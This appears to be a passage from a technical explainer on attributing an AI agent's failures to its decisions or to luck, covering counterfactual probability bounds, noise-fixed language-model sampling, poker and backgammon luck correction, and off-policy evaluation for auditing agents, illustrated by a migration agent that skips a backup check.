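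This division could affect how much blame someone deserves. A clinician should be able to predict how a drug will affect a patient, but may have no way to predict how an unfamiliar AI will respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate that if the clinician isn't responsible for the AI's later responses, the clinician deserves 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10.

An agent can influence the outcome and still receive a share of zero. In another experiment, a language model gives instructions to two agents that deliver objects. When the researchers make one agent pick up a different object, the language model sends it to a different destination. The method assigns the part of the effect that comes from the new destination entirely to the agent that makes the delivery, because the language model can't change the environment directly. An investigator who wants to know whether the instructions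 were at fault would have to examine them separately.

All these percentages depend on an assumption about luck called noise monotonicity. Any process of this kind can be modelled in a way that satisfies it, so data on how the process behaves can't show whether the assumption is true. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that bounds could replace the single estimates when the assumption is in doubt.

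### Bounds across all possible models

Haugh and Singal calculate such bounds for a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for routine scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if she had been scanned. Nobody knows when the cancer began, so they first estimate its likely course from her test results and the date of her death. They then search all the ways luck could carry over and report the lowest and highest PN. If experts are confident that scans never make a patient's outcome worse, the search can exclude every model in which they do.

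Such a search can become impractical for an agent that can meet many situations, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) avoid the search in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* by proving exact formulas for the bounds at each step. Without further assumptions, their formula gives the same range of 0.67 to 1 for the migration.

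Ranges this wide quickly become uninformative when they accumulate over many steps, so the researchers add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, applied to the outcome that occurred. The second is counterfactual monotonicity, which means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely. Under these assumptions, observing a loss after a skipped check can't lower the 10% chance of a loss after a check, so PN is at most 0.90.

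The Gumbel-max model can violate counterfactual monotonicity. In one example, an agent could have reached states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it reached state 1. From a different starting point, it would have reached state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. The observation gives no reason to favour either state, but the Gumbel-max model changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65.

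These bounds are less informative in more random environments. In a simple navigation task, the bounds on a counterfactual probability were on average 0.08 apart when the agent's moves were fairly predictable and 0.55 apart when they weren't. Lally and colleagues also compared policies that chose the best alternative actions under Gumbel-max with policies that guarded against the least favourable model. The cautious policies had better worst-case results in all five test environments, though they sometimes did worse on average.

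These formulas assume that the probability of every result is known exactly. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend them to probabilities estimated from a limited number of runs. They then look for the fewest action changes that would raise the expected result to a chosen level under every model consistent with the data. Methods based on Gumbel-max often reported that fewer changes were needed, so an investigator relying on them might wrongly conclude that correcting one action would have been enough.

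The number of changes needed also depends on what counts as a better result. In one run of the navigation task, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action sent it back towards the start, so it usually avoided the fire but never reached the goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in more than 60% of the counterfactual runs, even under an unfavourable model.

### Keeping a language model's noise fixed

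An investigator may also want to know what a language model would have chosen with a different input but the same sampling noise. Here the software can record the noise, so the investigator doesn't have to guess it.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that uses the Gumbel-max procedure to pick each token (a word or part of a word). The sampler stores the state of the random number generator at every token so that it can reproduce the same noise later. In the paper's illustration, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new noise, it may thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it says purple is the colour of lavender.

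Restarting with the same seed would not be enough, because the model now begins from a longer text and the first random draw would go to a different token. Chatzi and colleagues had two small models answer 2,000 questions and tested two separate one-token changes to each answer. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise. But many language models sample only from the most likely tokens, and this removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability.

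If nobody recorded the noise, the investigator can infer noise consistent with the finished text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this gives a range of possible continuations. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite student work so that it would earn a different score but still resemble the original.

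Replays alone give only a lower bound of 0.75 on the probability that the misleading log entry caused the migration agent to skip the check. If the engineer has recorded the sampler's noise and the choice comes down to a single token, they can find out whether the entry caused the skip in this run by deleting it and reusing the noise for that token. The answer depends on the sampler, since another sampler with the same probabilities could have chosen differently.

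Reused noise must also mean the same thing in the new scene as it did in the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, and so to confront the lion, even though its first choice was cautious. If the new scene has an extra option, there is no recorded noise for it.

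Pona and colleagues instead hold the meaning of the choice fixed, such as whether it was cautious or bold. They tested this on 250 short biographies, using a small language model altered to write about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they reused the noise for each token, but in only 4% when they held the profession fixed as the relevant meaning. Someone has to decide which meaning matters, though, and a different decision could change the answer.

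### When the answer is certain

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so there is no ambiguity about luck. An engineer can restore the exact state, force the check and see what would have happened. If the agent makes further random choices after the check, she also needs to control its sampling noise.

An equally definite answer is possible in a random environment if the environment records its random draws and each draw would still decide the same event after a different action. Shuffling fixes the order of the deck, so if the poker player's bet doesn't affect how many cards the dealer turns over, anyone who looks at the deck afterwards can tell which card would have come next.

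Simulators often lack this property because they take all their random numbers from one stream. Restoring the position in the stream reproduces the original run only if the actions stay the same. If the added backup check uses three random numbers, the transfer gets numbers that would otherwise have decided later events. The engineer can prevent this by giving each possible event its own random draw, such as one for whether a particular disk fails at 14:05.

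She also has to decide which events should stay the same. If the original transfer failed on its third network request, the simulator could make the third request fail again or make the network fail again at the same time of day. The two choices lead to different results if the check delays the transfer by half an hour. For a real migration, the network provider's records may settle which choice is right. If they show an outage from 14:00 to 14:20 and the check would have delayed the transfer until 14:30, the outage would not have affected it.

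## Dividing a result between decisions and luck

An investigator can also split an episode's result into a part that came from the agent's decisions and a part that came from luck. She needs a value function, which gives the expected final result from each situation, but she doesn't have to assume how the same luck would have played out after a different choice.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars. Both had the same expected winnings, so their choice of numbers contributed nothing and the difference in their winnings is luck. Longer episodes mix many choices with many random events, so the paper treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". The agent picks an action, nature picks the situation that follows, and the two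 alternate until the episode ends.

Each move changes the expected final result. Let V(s) be the expected result from situation s if a chosen reference policy takes over there. Let Q(s, a) be the expected result if the agent first takes action a and the reference policy takes over afterwards. If nature then picks situation s′, the two moves contribute:

advantage of the action = Q(s, a) − V(s)

luck = V(s′) − Q(s, a)

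Adding up all the moves gives the identity:

result = V(start) + all the advantages + all the luck terms

The sum is exact because everything except the final result cancels. V(s′) appears with a plus sign in one step's luck term and a minus sign in the next step's advantage, and each Q also appears once with each sign. The full version in the paper also covers rewards that arrive along the way and discounts later ones, which the migration example doesn't need.

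For the migration, let a loss count as 1 and a success as 0, so that higher values are worse. The agent loses data in 26% of its runs, so its expected loss at the start is 0.26. Skipping the check raises this to 0.30, and the loss itself raises it to 1. Measured against the agent's own policy, the result is:

1 = 0.26 + 0.04 + 0.70

Measured against a policy that always runs the check, it is:

1 = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70

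If the data had survived, the luck term would have been −0.30 and the total would have been 0. The decision term would still have been 0.20, because it depends only on what the investigator could have calculated before anyone knew the result.

The same calculation works in dollars. With a loss of $100,000 and a check that costs $1,000, the split against the careful policy is $11,000 + $19,000 + $70,000. The middle term is how much skipping the check raised the expected cost. If the check costs $25,000, the split becomes $35,000 − $5,000 + $70,000, and the middle term is negative because skipping lowered the expected cost. An investigator who counted only data losses would still get 0.20 and blame a reasonable decision, so the score has to include the cost of precautions.

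### Choosing the reference policy

The two splits differ because they compare the decision with different things. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets an action's advantage as its causal effect compared with what would normally have happened. If "normally" means following the agent's own policy, the advantages in any situation average to zero. The migration agent skips 80% of the time, with an advantage of 0.04, and checks 20% of the time, with an advantage of −0.16, so the weighted advantages cancel.

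The starting value therefore already includes the effect of a habit, so that effect does not show up separately. The table shows one case, a lost database and a skipped check, measured against four reference policies.

| Reference policy | Expected loss at the start | Decision | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Skips 2% of the time | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.70 |
| Skips 80% of the time | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
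| Always skips | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

If an agent always skips the check and an engineer measures it against its own policy, the decision term is zero. She would calculate an expected loss of 0.30 and attribute any loss above that to bad luck. This comparison reveals less of a mistake the more consistently the agent makes it, so an audit needs a reference policy from outside the agent.

The agent's own policy is still useful as a second reference, because the two together separate a habit from an unlucky draw. For the agent that skips 80% of the time:

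1 = 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.70

The risk of failure is 0.10 even with a check. The agent's habit of skipping the check adds 0.16, the random draw that produced a skip this time adds 0.04, and chance in the environment adds the rest. For the agent that skips 2% of the time, the habit adds only 0.004 and the draw adds 0.196.

A suitable outside reference is what a competent agent would do with the same information, such as following the company's written procedure. The values should also reflect only that information. In the earlier example, 25% of runs have a storage fault, and the company then loses data 90% of the time after a skipped check and 10% of the time after a completed one. Suppose the agent skipped the check and lost data in a run with a fault it couldn't have known about. Measured against a policy of always checking, the split is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.10. The first term is the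 risk of loss under that policy, the second is the risk added by the agent's decision, the third is the bad luck of having the fault, and the last is the bad luck of then losing data. If the investigator instead treats the fault as known when the agent chose, the decision term rises to 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The terms still sum to 1, but the investigator is now blaming the agent for something it couldn't see. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant.

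### Why the decision's share is 0.20 when its probability of necessity is at least 0.67

The decision accounts for 0.20 of the loss when compared with the careful policy. But the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that a check would have prevented this loss, is at least 0.67.

If checking never does harm, a check would have prevented 20 of the 30 losses in every 100 unchecked migrations. The decision term divides these 20 losses by all 100 migrations, giving 0.20, the expected harm that skipping the check adds before the result is known. PN divides them by the 30 migrations that failed, giving 0.67, the probability that a check would have prevented a loss that has already happened.

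The gap can be much wider. If a company loses data in 2% of migrations without a check and 0.1% with one, the decision term is 0.019 and the luck term is 0.98, but PN is at least 0.95. A manager who read that the loss was "98% luck" might conclude that a check would hardly have helped, even though it would almost certainly have saved the data.

PN and the decision term can even support opposite conclusions about the same decision. Suppose the poker player with a 51% chance of winning bets one chip to win one chip. The bet has an expected profit of 0.02 chips, and folding has an expected profit of zero. When the player loses, the result of −1 splits into 0.02 for the decision and −1.02 for luck. PN is 1 because folding would have saved the chip, but the decision term is positive.

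At the same loss rates, PN also rises if the check would have harmed some migrations, but the decision term stays at 0.20.

### Luck correction in backgammon and poker

Backgammon programs such as GNU Backgammon make this kind of split for every turn by estimating the value of each position. The luck in a roll is the value of the position after that roll, minus the average over all 36 equally likely rolls. The error in a move is the difference in value between the best move and the one the player made. The program compares each move with its own best play rather than the player's usual play, so a mistake the player makes in every game counts as an error every time.

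Separating decisions from luck is harder in poker than in backgammon or blackjack. Billings and Kan point out in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that those two games hide nothing that matters from the players, so each position has an objectively best move. In poker, there is generally no such move because opponents' cards are hidden.

Poker results are very noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game.) Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

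Luck correction makes each hand more informative. For every chance event, the evaluator subtracts the estimated value of the actual outcome from the average estimated value of all possible outcomes, and adds the difference to the player's winnings. This difference is the luck term with its sign reversed. The corrections average zero over many hands because the cards are dealt with the same probabilities that the evaluator used to calculate the average. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) showed that the corrected score is optimal if the value estimates are right, and unbiased even if they are wrong.

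The storage fault shows why wrong estimates do not change the average score. Suppose an engineer knows that 25% of runs have the fault, but believes that an unchecked migration fails in 50% of those runs, when the true rate is 90%. She correctly believes that the rate without the fault is 10%. Her average estimate is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20, so she subtracts 0.30 from the score of every run with the fault and adds 0.10 to every other run. These corrections cancel over many runs, and the average score is still the true 0.30. Better estimates would only reduce the variation between runs.

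Three related methods apply this idea to poker. Billings and Kan's DIVAT estimates values by having a fixed strategy play against itself. MIVAT accepts any value function, including one learned from past hands. Both correct for the luck of the cards. AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker players vary their play at random, so these choices add a lot of noise. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards that player could have held.

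In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by 18%, while AIVAT reduced it by more than 68%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs less than a tenth as many hands as the unadjusted results would. The size of the reduction depends on how accurate the value estimates are. In a much smaller poker game with almost perfect estimates, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. The same estimates were less accurate against an opponent who called or raised at random, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

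AIVAT measures how good a player is overall rather than how good a particular decision was. If an engineer applied it to the migration agent with exact values and full knowledge of the agent's policy, every run would score 0.26, whether or not the agent ran the check, because AIVAT removes the effect of the agent's choice along with the luck. To judge the decision, she would need to correct only for luck in the environment, as MIVAT does. Runs that skipped the check would then score 0.30, and runs that included it 0.10.

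### Value estimates tuned to the data

Wrong value estimates are guaranteed to do no harm only if the evaluator chooses them without looking at the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule, using 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against professionals. When they tuned the estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Players can't all win money from each other, and they consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate. By tuning the estimates separately for each conclusion, Kim and Sandholm could also make it appear, with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won or that every player had lost.

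They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before they see the data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. An engineer makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if she reads about the lost database and then adjusts her estimate of how risky it is to skip a check.

Poor estimates can also add noise. On the same hands, Pluribus lost 0.070 big blinds per hand before any correction, with a standard error of 0.088. After correction with AIVAT, which used the program's own strategy, the result was a gain of 0.048 with a standard error of 0.025. Kim and Sandholm did not have that strategy and trained a value function on only 1,000 hands at a time. Their corrected result had a standard error of 0.099, worse than with no correction. When they gave less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain, the error fell to 0.075, equivalent to needing 43%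 fewer hands than without the weighting. The weighting can introduce bias, but they estimated that it was small here.

Even with good estimates, the amount of luck in a game depends on how one defines luck. In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) analysed about 150,000 hands played against DeepStack, another poker program. For most players, the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variation in profit per hand. But in Burch and colleagues' simulated hands, MIVAT's corrections for the cards removed about a third of the variance.

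The players and hands were different, and so was the quantity measured. Cloud and Laber measure how far a particular order of the deck favours one player on average, over everything the players might do. If a card helps after one bet and hurts after another, the two effects can cancel out in that average. Their example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against a machine that chooses at random. If the player also chooses at random, none of the machine's choices favours either side on average, so their measure attributes no variation to chance, even though the game seems to the player to be decided entirely by luck. The migration split avoids this problem by measuring luck after the agent's actual choice.

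### Counterfactual credit for a single episode

An advantage measures the expected effect of a decision, so it is the same whether the data survived or not. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) instead measure how much each action contributed to the actual result. They replace some of the agent's actions with those of a baseline policy and simulate the episode again. Wherever the new run has the same situation and action as the original, they reuse the original random outcome, and elsewhere they draw a new one. They then divide the change in the result among the actions using Shapley values, as Shah did for replayed steps.

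The migration has only one decision, so that decision's credit is the actual result minus the expected result after the replacement. If the baseline always runs the check, the credit for the lost database is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, it skips the check again 80% of the time and the same luck produces the same loss, so the credit is 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18. An agent that always skips the check would again get zero credit against its own policy.

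The table compares the two measures against a policy that always checks.

| Result after a skipped check | Advantage | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost (30% of runs) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Data survived (70% of runs) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The averages agree, but in a single episode the counterfactual credit depends heavily on the result. A reviewer who used it to grade the decision would introduce outcome bias, praising the agent for skipping whenever the data happened to survive. It is better suited to measuring what the decision did in that episode.

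Its result there depends on the rule for drawing new luck. PN is 0.90 if the luck after a check is independent of the luck after a skip. Under other assumptions that fit the same failure rates, PN could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1. Li and colleagues note that any process of this type can be modelled with independent luck. They prove that the best policy stays the same, so the assumption is good enough for training, but it can change a diagnosis.

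Independent luck can assign credit even to an action that makes no difference. Suppose the command that starts the transfer also names a log file, and the agent could have chosen either of two names. The name doesn't affect the loss rate, so its advantage is zero. But if the company loses data and the simulation is rerun with the other name, the simulation also draws new luck for the transfer, and the loss rate after a skipped check is only 30%. Compared with a policy that always uses the other name, the command would receive a credit of 0.70. Over many runs these credits average zero, but in a single failed run they would be badly misleading.

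Li and colleagues tested their method on a simple task called SkillLuck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the reward, and the agent's later actions have no effect. In the training version, the flip comes near the start of the branch, so replacing the last action doesn't repeat the flip.

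Advantages and counterfactual credit both correctly give zero to the last action on the luck branch, but they differ on the first action. Suppose an agent that acts at random takes the skill branch, chooses the right last action and earns 1. Each branch is worth 0.5 to a random agent, so the first action has an advantage of zero and the last has an advantage of 0.5. Under Li and colleagues' rules, without discounting, the first action gets 0.125 credit and the last gets 0.375. The total is still 0.5, but the first action now gets some credit for making the successful last action possible.

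When the training rewards contained no extra noise, several older methods did as well as the new method or better. With moderate noise, the new method learned the skill branch more reliably than any of them.

The choice of baseline mattered in another test, where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was a random policy, almost every step received similar credit, because a random agent would probably have gone wrong at any of them. With a baseline policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

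Like replay, the method needs an environment that can return to earlier situations.

### Where the values could come from

The terms of the identity always add up to the result, even if the values are wrong, so an investigator needs a reason other than the sum to trust her values. For example, if she believes that skipping the check leads to a loss only 15% of the time, she gets 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.85, which also equals 1.

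In backgammon and poker, the rules never change, the probabilities of dice and cards are known, and a program can play against itself millions of times. An agent that works with company databases, websites and other people's software has none of these advantages.

The most direct way to estimate values for such an agent is to run replays under the reference policy. If an engineer ran 100 replays for each choice in the migration, her 95% interval for the decision term would run from about 0.09 to 0.31. To split a full 50-step episode, she needs a value before and after each action. That is about 100 values, or about 10,000 replays at 100 replays each. She also needs a working version of the reference policy to make the later decisions in each replay.

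Pan and Schölkopf instead train a model on recorded runs to estimate the starting value, the advantages and the luck terms so that they add up to the recorded results. The model can learn from runs by any policy, but the luck terms have to average zero under the environment's true probabilities, and it usually has to estimate those probabilities too. In tests on simplified Atari games, leaving out the luck terms made little difference when the game had no randomness but led to worse play when it did. The correct solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the recorded policy has some chance of producing every possible transition, which is unrealistic for an agent with access to the internet.

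An engineer could also ask a language model to read the log up to a certain point and estimate the chance of failure. She should collect these estimates before the model can see the result, then check them against many other runs. When the model estimates a 30% risk, about 30% of those runs should fail. However, a model that gave every migration a 26% risk would pass this test, because the agent loses data in 26% of its runs. Its estimate would be the same before and after the decision, so the decision's share of the result would always be zero. The engineer therefore also needs to force both choices in a sample of migrations and check whether the model's estimates change as much as the failure rates do.

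An auditor can skip most of this work if she is checking a single decision. She needs only the expected result under the reference policy just before the decision and just after it. She can group everything that happened earlier into one total and everything that happened later into another, without explaining either.

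## Estimating from logs how a different policy would have done

An engineer can't always re-run an agent or force its choices. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the agent may make payments that nobody can safely repeat. But if the company has logged many past episodes, she can use them to estimate how often a different policy would have failed. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. The policy that produced the logs is the logging policy, and the one she wants to assess is the target policy. In the migration example, the logging policy runs the backup check in 20% of migrations, and the target policy always runs it.

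### Importance sampling

The basic method, importance sampling, weights each logged episode by how much more often the target policy would have produced it:

weight = probability of the action under the target policy / its probability under the logging policy

estimate = average of (weight × result) over all logged episodes

A migration that included the check gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one that skipped it gets 0/0.8 = 0. In 100 logged migrations, the agent runs the check about 20 times and loses data in two of those. Each loss counts five times, so the estimated loss rate under "always check" is 10/100 = 10%, which is correct. The audited failure adds nothing to the weighted sum, because a policy that always checks would never have produced it.

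*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why the method is unbiased. The probability of an episode depends on the agent's choices and on the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its part cancels when the episode's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other. The investigator therefore needs to know only how likely the agent was to take each action, not how backups fail. But the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, a requirement called coverage.

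An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. With 100 logged migrations, the standard error is 7 percentage points. With five, it is about 31 points, and the estimate is 0% about nine times in ten and 100% or more the rest of the time. A hundred runs with the check forced would give a standard error of 3 points, so 100 logged migrations give about the same precision as 18 forced runs.

### Why long episodes need so much data

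Suppose the agent moves ten databases in each episode and decides separately whether to check each backup. The weight of an episode is then the product of ten ratios. The agent runs all ten checks in 0.2¹⁰ of its episodes, or about one in ten million. Such an episode has a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of containing one. If it contains none, every weight is zero, and the estimated loss rate is therefore zero.

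*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves with a similar example that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The logging policy picks one of two actions at random at each of H steps. The target policy always picks the first action, and an episode earns a reward of 1 only if it takes the first action at every step. A logged episode matches the target policy with probability 1/2ᴴ, and a matching episode has a weight of 2ᴴ. With n episodes, the variance of the estimate is (2ᴴ − 1)/n. A 95% chance of at least one match requires about 3,000 episodes at 10 steps and about three million at 20.

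That is a worst case, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows exponential growth under fairly general conditions. The logging policy has to settle into a stable long-run pattern of situations and actions, and the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities has to stay between two fixed positive limits. Once episodes are long enough, the variance grows at least exponentially with their length, at a rate that depends on how much the policies differ. Almost all the weights shrink towards zero, and a few are enormous.

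The problem is much smaller if the two policies are close. If the target policy checks each of the ten backups 22% of the time instead of 20%, no ratio exceeds 1.1 and no episode has a weight above 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

The problem also shrinks if the policies differ at only a few steps. Suppose a migration takes 50 steps and the target policy is the same agent, except that it always runs the check. The other 49 ratios all equal 1, so the weight is still 5 or 0. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about policies composed of multi-step routines. If only one three-step routine changes and it occurs once per episode, estimation is only as hard as it would be for a three-step task. An investigator can therefore often use logs to assess a change to one decision, but rarely to assess a new model, which changes the probability of every action.

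### Other estimators and what they assume

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted sum of results by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. For the migration, this gives the loss rate among the migrations with a check. Its advantage is clearest when the investigator counts surviving databases instead of lost ones. With 100 migrations, the ordinary estimate of the survival rate has a standard error of 19 points, because it varies with the number of checks that happen to be in the log. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 6.7 points whether the investigator counts surviving or lost databases. It is slightly biased in small samples, and long episodes remain a problem. In Guo and colleagues' example, the weighted estimate stays at zero until the first match appears, so it too can need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes.

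Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a choice can't affect results that came before it. If an episode produces a result r at each step and w is the ratio for that step, then:

estimate = average of [w₁r₁ + w₁w₂r₂ + … + (w₁w₂…w_H)r_H]

With ten databases, the loss of the first gets a weight of 5 or 0, but the loss of the tenth can still get a weight of nearly ten million. Per-decision importance sampling doesn't help when the only result comes at the end, and it can even increase the variance, because errors at different steps may reinforce one another. In one of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with ordinary importance sampling and 0.27 with the per-decision version.

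An investigator can also drop the weights of earlier choices that don't affect a later result. If each check affects only its own database, estimating the loss from the tenth check requires only that check's weight. Guo and colleagues show that dropping weights adds no bias if they are uncorrelated with the rest of the weighted result. Their estimator sets the number of weights to keep by measuring this correlation. In a simulation designed to suit it, with fifty nearly independent parts per episode, it reduced the squared error at least tenfold compared with the standard methods.

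Model-based methods use the logs to estimate what follows each action in each situation, then calculate how the target policy would do. Fitted Q evaluation, a close relative, estimates the expected final result directly. It repeatedly fits a function to the logs so that the value of each action equals the immediate result plus the value of the next situation under the target policy:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + average of Q(s′, a′) over the target policy's choices a′

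These methods avoid long products of ratios but rely on the fitted function. Jiang and Xie describe a known case in which fitted Q evaluation diverges even with unlimited data and a family of functions that includes the right answer. Ruling this out requires the family to also contain the result of every intermediate update, and a richer family can make that condition harder to meet.

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision:

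estimate = average of [prediction for the target policy + weight × (result − prediction for the logged action)]

Suppose the model predicts that 15% of migrations with a check lose data, but only 10% of those in the logs do. The weighted correction then averages −5 points, which brings the estimate back to 10%. Luck correction in poker works on the same principle, where poor value estimates add noise but no bias. The estimator is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right.

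The last group of methods compares how often the two policies reach each situation, instead of comparing whole episodes:

estimate = average of the sum over steps of [d_target(s, a) / d_logging(s, a)] × r

Here d is the probability that a policy reaches situation s at that step and takes action a. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with positions arranged in a circle. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 80% of the time. Ten anticlockwise moves in a row have an ordinary weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. But each policy visits every position equally often in the long run, so each move needs only its own ratio, 4 for anticlockwise or 0.25 for clockwise, however long the episode is.

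*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares how the squared error depends on the number of steps H and episodes n when the sets of situations and actions are finite. In the table, τ is the largest ratio between the policies' chances of reaching a situation, multiplied by the largest ratio between their action probabilities.

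| Method | Squared error | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | exp(H)/n | Known action probabilities |
| Doubly robust | exp(H)/n | Known action probabilities, with a model to reduce noise |
| Visits to situations | H³τ/n | Situations that recur, and known action probabilities |
| Visits to situations and actions, fitted Q or model-based | H²τ/n | Situations and actions that recur |

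All four methods also need coverage. If the description of the situations is wrong, the methods in the last two rows have a further error that more data can't remove.

Yin and colleagues also give a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The methods in the last row approach this limit as the log grows. For a single decision, the limit is the average of weight² × (variance of the result after that action), divided by n. For 100 migrations, this gives 0.2 × 25 × 0.09/100 = 0.0045, a standard error of 6.7 points. The ordinary estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so no unbiased method could do much better with that log.

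Visit-based methods work best when the same situations recur often. If each episode has ten decisions about whether to check a database, and each decision affects only that database, 100 episodes contain 1,000 comparable decisions. About 200 of them include a check, and the standard error for the loss rate per database falls to about 2 points. But a language model usually reads everything that has happened so far, and two long transcripts are almost never identical, so someone has to reduce them to a description such as "backup unchecked, transfer not started". If that description leaves out a disk warning, the estimate may be biased. Ordinary importance sampling is noisier, but its main advantage is that it needs no such description.

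### Confidence intervals and predictions for single episodes

After 100 logged migrations, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side would put the loss rate under "always check" between −4% and 24%, although a negative rate is impossible. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid at any sample size, but it allows for the largest possible weight and here runs from 0% to 78%. For a single decision, the Wilson interval can be applied to the two losses in 20 migrations with a check, giving 3% to 30%. That range includes the agent's own loss rate of 26%, so 100 migrations are too few to rule out that always checking would make no difference. With 400 migrations and the same proportions, the Wilson interval is 5% to 19%, which excludes 26%.

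More complicated estimators need other techniques, such as the bootstrap, which redraws whole episodes from the log many times and recalculates the estimate each time. According to Yin and colleagues, this gives valid intervals for fitted Q evaluation in large samples, provided the logs have good coverage and the fitted functions are flexible enough.

All these intervals are for an average. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) instead predicts a range for the result of a single new case under the target policy. The method builds on conformal prediction, which measures how far past results fell from a model's predictions and makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. It weights the past cases much as importance sampling does, to account for the change of policy. The guarantee holds in small samples, but this version applies only to one-step decisions.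 *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022), a separate paper, extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

These ranges are useful for quantities such as how long a migration will take, but less useful for yes-or-no results. If 10% of migrations with a check lose data, predicting that the data will survive is right 90% of the time. A prediction that must be right 95% of the time therefore has to include both outcomes, which makes it uninformative. The methods also forecast new episodes without using the fact that the audited migration failed, so they can't establish how that migration would have gone with a check.

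### Actions the agent never takes

When an agent almost always makes the same choice, its logs contain few examples of the alternative. If the migration agent ran the check in only 2% of migrations, each migration with the check would have a weight of 50, and the investigator would need about 1,000 migrations instead of 100 for a standard error of 7 points. If the agent never ran the check, more logs would not help.

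Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps "audit blind spots" and propose filling them with a limited number of test runs. They choose the runs that make the combined data most like what the target policy would produce. They measure the mismatch as the sum of d_target²/d_combined, which is 1 for a perfect match. They also prove an upper bound on the squared error, proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of episodes.

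For 100 logged migrations, the mismatch is 1/0.2 = 5. Adding 25 forced checks raises the share with a check to 45 of 125 and lowers the mismatch to 2.8. This lowers the limit on the squared error by 56%, whereas adding 25 ordinary migrations would lower it by 20%. Li and colleagues found that their test runs improved estimates in two simulated control tasks and in a driving study based on real vehicle logs. The method requires running the agent, so it suits cases where a few supervised runs are safe but a full set of replays is too expensive.

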